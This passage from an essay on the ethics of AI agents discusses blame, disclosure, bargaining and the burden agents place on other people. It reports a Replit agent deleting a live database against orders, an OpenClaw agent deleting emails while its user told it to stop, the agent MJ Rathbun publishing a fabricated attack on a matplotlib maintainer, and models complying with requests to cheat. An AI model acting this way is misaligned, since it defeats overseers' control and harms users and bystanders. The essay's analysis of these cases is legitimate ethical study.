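The numbers in the table are counts of reported incidents, so they can't show how likely each failure is. To calculate a rate, the researchers would need the number of tasks agents completed without trouble, which nobody recorded. Journalists are more likely to report a deleted database than a slightly worse phone contract, and companies may keep quiet about failures they catch themselves. The search also missed some cases. When Wang and colleagues checked 280 of the records they had left out, 23 belonged in the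 study, which suggests the databases contain roughly 230 more.

Comparing the two columns is also risky because the incidents run from 2016 to 2026 and the more independent systems are mostly recent. Some of the differences may come from newer technology or changes in what journalists cover. The researchers also developed their categories from a collection of mostly less independent systems, which partly explains why all 12 kinds occur at both levels. But the contrast between 6 and 54 late discoveries is what we would expect if agents often finish before anyone can react.

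Wang and colleagues conclude that users need controls that fall between handing everything over to an agent and switching it off. The law and the provider's terms may make users responsible for an agent long before they have such controls.

### Blame and the person in the chain

A responsibility gap arises when software causes harm and nobody seems to have had enough knowledge and control to deserve the blame. In the Replit case, the founder using the agent had forbidden the deletion. Replit's engineers didn't choose it and could not have listed everything their agent might do. The agent produced an accurate account of its mistake, but it can't pay compensation or suffer a penalty.

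*Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* (2026) denies that such gaps leave nobody responsible. It compares AI with older artificial servants, such as the bronze giant Talos and the Golem, and argues that the danger comes from people shifting responsibility away from themselves rather than from the machine's independence. The Replit case fits this argument. Somebody decided to give the agent the power to delete a live database without a technical lock, and that was a mistake even if nobody could have predicted this particular deletion.

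Once we have shown that people are responsible, we still have to decide which people. Replit supplied the agent, and the founder used it on a live system. Wang and colleagues suggest that whoever configured the agent is partly responsible when the problem lies in what a user could see, stop or undo. That seems fair, and for most consumer products it will usually make the provider partly responsible.

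Providers have an incentive to blame the user instead. In 2019, the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish used the phrase "moral crumple zone" for people who absorb the blame for an automated system they barely control. The phrase refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Tomašev and colleagues warn against putting people into chains of agents to absorb blame. A user who taps "approve" on his 143rd request of the week risks being blamed in this way, because he is on record as having agreed.

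Adam Schiavi, a doctor and bioethicist, argues in Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem* that every agent should have a publicly named person who authorised it and answers for what it does. He proposed this after an agent published a personal attack on a volunteer programmer. The proposal would stop owners from blaming their software, which he calls "responsibility laundering". The named person would also set limits on what the agent may do and have an absolute right to switch it off.

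A right to stop an agent is useful only if there is a reliable way to stop it. Wang and colleagues describe a director at Meta, who worked on AI alignment, watching an OpenClaw agent delete messages from her Gmail inbox. She repeatedly told it to stop, but it had deleted more than 200 emails by the time she reached her computer and ended the process. Under Schiavi's proposal, she would presumably be the named person, and so would answer for deletions she was trying to prevent. A provider should have to supply a reliable way to stop its agent before it can fairly blame the user.

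Users of an AI moral advisor have less of an excuse, because they still act for themselves. Suppose the woman with the coffee cup puts it in the wrong bin because her advisor misidentified the plastic. She isn't to blame, since she had a train to catch and good reason to trust the software on a matter of fact. A man has a weaker excuse if he refuses to help his brother because an advisor told him that his principles required him to refuse. He could have thought about whether that was right, and he can't transfer his responsibility to software, which can't be held responsible for anything. He would have a better excuse if the provider had misled him about how the advice worked.

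A user may not know that an agent has acted, so it makes more sense to judge the user by how they delegated than by what the agent did. The user is at fault for giving the agent a careless instruction or unlimited access to their bank account, but not merely because it acted in their name.

### The Air Canada ruling

Courts can decide who pays for an agent's mistake without deciding who deserves blame. *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* describes how an Air Canada chatbot mistakenly offered a customer a discounted bereavement fare in November 2022. The customer and the airline disagreed about whether the offer was binding, and in February 2024 a tribunal ruled that it was. The ruling was sensible because the airline chose to use the chatbot and could correct it, while the customer had no way to know that it was wrong.

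The same reasoning could count against a user whose own agent accepts a phone contract in his name. The phone company can argue that it relied on the user's agent just as the passenger relied on the airline's chatbot. But the user, unlike an airline, can't spread the cost of a mistake over millions of tickets or repair the software. A fair rule might hold him to the contract, so that the phone company can rely on it, but let him recover the cost from the agent's provider if the agent went beyond his instructions. The Air Canada ruling doesn't settle this, because it concerned a company's own chatbot.

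Longer chains of agents make recovery harder. The user's agent might hire a second agent to cancel the old contract, which might hire a third to negotiate the fee. Tomašev and colleagues propose that each party answer to the one that hired it. They also propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the user for new authority. This would spare the user from investigating companies he has never heard of. Providers would probably charge for accepting the risk, but they can judge it better than he can.

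### Instructions that leave room for cheating

Some people may prefer not to know exactly what their agent is doing. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, Nature, 2025) tested whether people cheat more when they can leave the details to a machine. Participants saw ten die rolls in private and earned one cent for reporting a 1, two cents for a 2, and so on up to six, which meant they could earn more by lying.

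In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a machine to do it in one of three ways.

| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the numbers themselves | 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

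In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern. The researchers' explanation is that people want to profit without seeing themselves as cheats. People who write "if the die shows 2, report 6" know they are lying, but turning a dial towards profit lets them tell themselves that the machine worked out the rest. People may also have chosen the dial's middle settings as a compromise, though changing the labels at its two ends made no real difference. Participants could earn at most 60 cents, and people might behave differently with more at stake.

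Typed instructions produced less cheating than the dial. When 390 people wrote instructions in their own words, about a quarter asked for some cheating, about the same share as in the group that wrote explicit rules. They were not significantly more likely to ask machines to cheat than to ask people. In a later experiment on reporting income for tax, participants intended machines to declare 82.9% of their earnings and people to declare 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference. The form of the instruction therefore seems to matter more than whether it goes to a machine or a person. However, a typed instruction such as "Get me the biggest refund you can" is as vague as a setting on the dial.

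The researchers then compared how people and machines carried out the instructions. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary from the institute that led the research, gives these figures for requests to cheat as much as possible:

| Task | People who complied | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting die rolls | 42% | 93% |
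| Declaring income for a tax that went to the Red Cross | 26% | 61% |

The people who refused gave up a bonus. Other models of the time also mostly complied. A general reminder about fairness and integrity reduced cheating only somewhat. The most effective measure was a sentence at the end of the user's message that explicitly banned misreporting in that task. Köbis and colleagues don't find this encouraging, because somebody would have to write a separate ban for every way of cheating, and a user who wants to cheat won't add one.

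These models are now old, and newer ones differ widely from one another. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, a 2026 experiment with 420 teams of AI agents, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, while GPT-5.6 Sol always did. DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated 45% of the time alongside an honest teammate and 98% of the time alongside a dishonest one. Unlike the Nature study, this experiment varied how a teammate behaved rather than what a person asked for. But the range suggests that dishonesty depends heavily on how a company builds its model. A user who wanted new-customer discounts under six invented names once had to lie himself or find someone willing to lie for him. Now he may only have to ask an agent for the lowest price, and whether anything stops the fraud could depend on which agent he bought.

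## What is owed to people on the other side

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted code to matplotlib, a free program that scientists use to draw graphs. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers who maintain it, rejected the code. The agent then looked him up online and published a blog post of about 1,100 words accusing him of insecurity, hypocrisy and prejudice against AI.

Shambaugh, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, describes the rejection of the agent's code as routine. The volunteers were struggling with a surge of poor AI-written code, so they accepted new code only if a person who understood the changes was involved. They had also set this task aside for beginners. Shambaugh had spent more time describing and testing the improvement than it would have taken him to make it, because he wanted a newcomer to learn from it. The agent's post ignored this context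 and presented invented details as facts.

The agent later apologised, but its attack stayed online. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, mostly from people who had followed a link straight to its post. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story using quotations attributed to him, which it later admitted AI had made up. Shambaugh knew how such agents worked and spent hours that day writing a reply. Many people in his position would have lacked both the knowledge and the time.

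### What the operator ordered

The agent's operator came forward anonymously and said they had told it to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. When the agent reported a maintainer's comment, the operator said, they usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared, but left the agent running for six days afterwards.

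The operator also shared the file that defined the agent's personality. It included a description of the agent as a programming "God" and instructions to have strong opinions, not to stand down, and not to be an "asshole". The agent could edit this file, and the operator did not know when some of the more combative lines were added.

The best evidence that the agent acted alone is its activity record. Shambaugh found that it had worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours into that period. But nobody has verified the operator's story or produced records of the instructions, and the personality file could be made up. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent. The AI Incident Database's *Report 6870* (2026) lists the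 case under a heading that includes "allegedly".

Shambaugh thinks the exact answer matters little, because either someone has an easy way to harass people or software has attacked a person who got in its way. That is right for him as the target, but how much the operator is to blame depends on whether they were malicious or careless. Even in the most innocent version the operator is at fault, because someone who lets an agent publish on its own, and tells it not to ask first, has accepted that strangers will be the first to read what it writes.

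A user can at least change an agent's settings or stop using it. Shambaugh could do neither, and neither could some of the people affected by the incidents that Wang and colleagues collected, such as customers who lost a cloud service because of an agent they had never dealt with. Four-way alignment gives such people a claim as members of society, but it barely covers what an agent owes the particular person it is writing to.

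### An apology that nobody made

Suppose Ana forgets a friend's birthday dinner. Her agent notices the missed entry in her calendar and sends a warm apology while she is asleep. The friend is touched and writes back to forgive her. If the friend also has an agent, it might send the forgiveness too, and the apology could be made and accepted without either person knowing.

Selinger objected that automated affection deceives people and lacks the attention that gives affection its value. Danaher defended messages written in advance, but that defence doesn't apply to Ana, who neither chose the words nor meant them. She may well be sorry when she finds out, but her friend received a message saying she already was.

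The agent would be more honest if it wrote, "This is Ana's agent. She missed your dinner." That wouldn't mislead the friend, but it wouldn't give her an apology either. Apologising involves admitting a fault and usually promising to do better, and Ana can't have admitted a fault she doesn't know about. MJ Rathbun's apology had the same defect. Shambaugh knew that software had written it, so it didn't deceive him, but it committed nobody to anything, and the post it apologised for was still there.

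In an experiment by Pochampally and colleagues, some students regretted emails that their agent had sent without showing them first. A professor who received such an email would have at least as good a reason as the student to want a person to check it before it was sent, since she would assume that the student had read it.

### How recipients judge AI-written messages

Experiments can separate the two objections, at least roughly, by showing people the same words but varying what they know about the author. In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025) asked 280 people to imagine planning a neighbourhood event with a friend called John and receiving a message from him. Half saw a label saying that AI had helped write parts of the message. Everyone rated John's warmth from 1 to 7.

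| John's message | Without a label | With the AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Apologises | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Thanks them | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Boasts | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blames them | 4.08 | 4.22 |

When John apologised or gave thanks, a label saying he had used AI lowered his ratings by about a point. The label made no significant difference when he boasted or blamed. If people simply disliked anyone who used AI, his ratings should have fallen in all four cases. Khadpe and colleagues conclude that the label makes a message weaker evidence about its sender, whether good or bad. When asked why John had used AI, participants most often said he needed help finding the words, and very few thought he didn't care.

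The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* summarises six studies by Scott Claessens and colleagues, with 3,935 British participants. Across many kinds of task, participants thought worse of people who used AI, especially for love letters, apologies and wedding vows. They saw these users as less caring, less authentic and lazier, even when the users had been open about it and had good reasons. Since open users deceive nobody, the lower opinion of them must have another cause, and the obvious candidates are lost effort and care.

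A deceived recipient cannot complain until she finds out. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (Zhu and Molnar, 2025) showed 647 Americans an email from someone called Alex, such as a thank-you note or a job application. ChatGPT had written all the emails. The study combined ten ratings of Alex into a score on which 0 was average and 1 was a standard deviation on a single rating. People who believed that Alex had written every word gave him 0.39, and those who knew that AI had written it gave him -0.94. People who were told nothing about who wrote it gave him 0.43, about the same as those who believed he had written it himself.

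Another group was told that the email might have been written by either Alex or AI. Their average rating was 0.13, about a fifth of the way from the rating for Alex (0.39) to the rating for AI (-0.94). If people average the two ratings, weighted by how likely each author is, this group responded as if the chance of AI authorship were about 19%. Yet 46% of the participants had used AI to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks.

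Dolan (2026) reports in *People remain "blissfully ignorant" of AI use in everyday messages* that Zhu and Molnar repeated the experiment seven months later with 654 people and new messages, including a text apologising for a cancelled dinner. Recipients' beliefs about how much thought went into a message and how well it reflected the sender's feelings fully accounted for the penalty. Heavy users of AI were no more suspicious than anyone else.

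All these studies used imaginary senders, and a real friend's history would count for more than one message. They also tested AI that drafts for a person, whereas an agent that apologises on its own initiative gives recipients even less evidence of thought. But the results do show why we shouldn't judge automated messages by whether recipients are content, since a recipient may be content, as Ana's friend is, because she has been misled.

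### Saying that it is an agent, and whose

The experiments also show why disclosure can't be left to the sender's conscience. Alex loses a great deal if he admits that he used AI and nothing if he keeps quiet. People who admit using AI, or who write their own messages badly, then compare poorly with those who use it and hide it. A provider can remove the advantage of hiding it by having its agents identify themselves by default.

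An agent may not need to disclose that it is writing in the user's place when it sends a purely practical message, such as a text that the user's train is late. The case for disclosure is much stronger when the agent carries on a conversation, because the other person is spending time and attention on a user who isn't taking part.

Many people on a dating app were more willing to use an agent than to deal with someone else's. In *Delegation Asymmetry in Agentic Recommender Systems*, Leshchikova, Zaytsev and colleagues (2026) analysed a survey of 2,617 users of the app Fledge.Love. Users were asked how they would feel about having an agent talk to potential partners for them, and about receiving a reply from someone else's agent. Of those who answered fully, 40.7% were keener on sending an agent than on dealing with one, and 2.1% were the reverse. About a quarter belonged to a group in which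 nearly everyone wanted to try an agent of their own, or might want to, but only 10% would fully engage with one that contacted them.

The two questions were worded differently, which may explain some of the gap. Even so, many people apparently want to do to others what they would not accept themselves. Leshchikova and colleagues consider a rule that only people willing to receive agents' messages may send them, and estimate that it would exclude about 65% of would-be senders. The rule seems fair, but it could still allow an agent to contact somebody who hates the idea. Asking recipients for consent would protect them directly. It would also benefit senders, since the researchers estimate that agents contacting only the most receptive quarter of users would get about three times as much engagement per message.

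Knowing that one is dealing with an agent is often not enough. Shambaugh knew from the start that he was dealing with one, and he still had nobody to complain to. He calls for rules that make operators liable, make agents traceable to their operators, and impose duties on the platforms where agents operate. Operators could be traceable without being publicly named, which matters because people may have good reasons to stay anonymous. A collector may send somebody to bid at an auction without giving her own name, but the auction house knows who will pay. Similarly, a platform could keep an operator's identity confidential and release it only if the agent did harm. This would protect privacy better than Schiavi's proposal to name the responsible person publicly, and it would have been enough for Shambaugh.

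So far, the law does more to ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI than that they know whom it works for. *EEFA* (Pallikala and Hariprasad, 2026), a proposed set of ethical tests for agents, refers to the transparency duties in Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act. The article requires providers to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. This requirement plainly fits an agent chatting on a dating app, but it fits less easily when an agent sends a single email in its user's name. It also doesn't require the agent to say whom it works for. A duty on providers is also hard to enforce against software like OpenClaw, which ran the agent MJ Rathbun, because anyone can install it at home.

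Pallikala and Hariprasad point out that an agent could complete 95% of its email tasks while misrepresenting itself to the people it wrote to, and the usual tests of ability would not detect this. They propose testing whether agents identify themselves to outsiders, but have not yet run the tests.

### Between patient and doctor

In medicine, it can matter a great deal whose agent is asking. Ranisch and Salloch (2026), in *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship*, expect patients and doctors to deal with each other increasingly through agents, some of which may come from clinics, databases or insurance companies. A patient might describe her back pain frankly to an agent that helps her doctor choose a treatment, but more carefully if she knew that it also helped an insurer decide what to pay for.

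The doctor also needs to know whose words he is reading. If the patient's agent reports that she would rather avoid surgery, she may have said so that morning, or the agent may have inferred it from things she wrote last year. He can find out by asking her, and he should certainly do so before treating an agent's "yes" as her consent, since she is the one who will have the operation.

Ranisch and Salloch describe possible changes rather than measured ones. They think agents could leave patients better informed and less dependent on a doctor's authority. But patients may also come to expect doctors to explain and vouch for whatever the agents recommend. Software that never sounds impatient or unsure could make a tired doctor's honest "I don't know" look like incompetence, and the doctor would then suffer for failing to meet a standard set by other people's agents.

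Some writers suggest judging changes that AI agents bring to the doctor-patient relationship by the purpose of medicine, which on one influential view is healing. If patients do as well or better when agents take part, it may be acceptable for the relationship to change. This test works well for booking a scan or explaining a prescription, but less well when a doctor has to tell a woman that her cancer has returned. People sometimes rate AI as more empathic than physicians, and an agent might well choose kinder words. But she may want her doctor to have thought about her before speaking, and measuring her health a year later won't show whether he did.

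### Bargaining with a better agent

Attention matters much less when two agents haggle over a price, but one side may still have the better agent. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) describes simulated bargaining between buyers and sellers in a supply chain. When GPT-5.2 sold to GPT-5-mini, a weaker model from the same company, it earned $931. When they swapped roles, GPT-5-mini earned $680 as the seller. The study found that having the better model helped buyers as well.

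The gap looks smaller in *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), which simulated consumer purchases. Buyers with weaker agents paid roughly 2% more than they would have if both sides had used strong ones. The two results aren't directly comparable, since one concerns profits and the other prices, and newer models may bargain differently. Even a 2% difference would cost a household that spent $30,000 a year through such an agent about $600.

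A natural reply is that people already hire lawyers of unequal skill, and few people think a company wrongs a former employee merely by having a better lawyer than she can afford. Agents might even narrow the gap, because someone who could never afford a professional negotiator can now use a fairly good AI agent. Even a mediocre agent may do better than its user would have done alone, and she then gains from it even if her richer neighbour gains more.

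The reply shows that unequal skill is not in itself a wrong, but the comparison with lawyers is less reassuring than it sounds. Many societies try to reduce unequal representation by providing legal aid, and lawyers have professional duties that limit what they may do to the other side. An agent told to get the lowest price may have no such limits, and people find it easier to be dishonest when they can leave the details to a machine. Lawsuits are also rare, while an agent could haggle over every grocery purchase.

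Price tags protect people who are bad at haggling, since a shy customer and a pushy one pay the same for tomatoes in a supermarket. If shops let their agents negotiate each sale, the customer with the cheapest agent would tend to pay most, and she would probably never find out, because she wouldn't see what others paid. The seller owes her honest answers, though not an agent evenly matched with hers. Keeping a posted price that any customer can accept would protect her from much of the remaining disadvantage.

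### Forty plumbers

An agent can also impose on people by sending polite requests to a great many of them. Suppose a man needs a new boiler, and a plumber takes 15 minutes to prepare a quote. If he has to telephone, he may ask three plumbers, who spend 45 minutes in total. His agent can ask forty as easily as three. If it does, the plumbers spend ten hours preparing quotes, and 39 of them get nothing for it.

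A man might save perhaps $50 by having his agent ask forty plumbers for quotes. If every customer's agent does the same, a plumber has to write about forty quotes for each job he wins. He will have to raise his prices to cover that time, charge for quotes or stop answering strangers. An elderly neighbour who phones about her own boiler may then get no reply, although she has never used an agent, and the man won't see how this affects her.

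The matplotlib volunteers faced the same problem with code. An agent can produce a proposed change in minutes, but a person still has to read it, and the effort Shambaugh put into teaching a newcomer was wasted on software that would not become a regular contributor. Agents could take over some of the reading, but that would not help the project find and train new volunteers. A similar approach would make sense for boiler quotes, which a plumber's agent could prepare, because nobody minds if two machines exchange prices.

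Requests should not have to be hard work, because effort keeps out people who are ill, busy or bad at forms as well as frivolous requests. A company that makes customers wait an hour on the telephone to cancel a contract has little right to complain when customers' agents do the waiting, since it created the burden and could end it by letting them cancel online. Volunteers and small traders usually haven't created such burdens, so an agent should be much more sparing with their time.

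### What the user may not do

Most accounts agree at least that an agent may not do what its user may not do. The operator would have been to blame for personally publishing false accusations about Shambaugh, so having an agent publish them is no better. This limit also rules out lying to a seller about a rival offer or reading a flatmate's letters to find a discount.

A rule that let an agent do whatever its user is free to do would be too loose. Suppose Ana owes her friend an apology. She is free to apologise, and she should, but her agent can't do it for her. The same is true of a patient's consent to surgery and a wedding vow. These acts depend on a particular person doing them, so the agent has to leave them alone or help its user do them herself.

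The limit is also too loose for actions taken in large numbers. Anyone may ask a plumber for a quote, write a harsh review or send a stranger a message on a dating app. Laws and manners could allow such things freely partly because they took effort, so nobody did them very often. Shambaugh warns that one person with a hundred agents could target thousands of people. If the agents stuck to true but unkind remarks, each post might be legal, and the victims would still be miserable for weeks.

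One could tighten the rule by asking what would happen if everyone's agent behaved the same way. Requesting forty quotes fails that test, while requesting three passes. But a user can hardly apply the test, because he doesn't know how many other people need a boiler this week. The provider of a popular agent can see how many requests the agent is sending and to whom, so it could have the agent ask three plumbers first and try others only if those are busy or too expensive.
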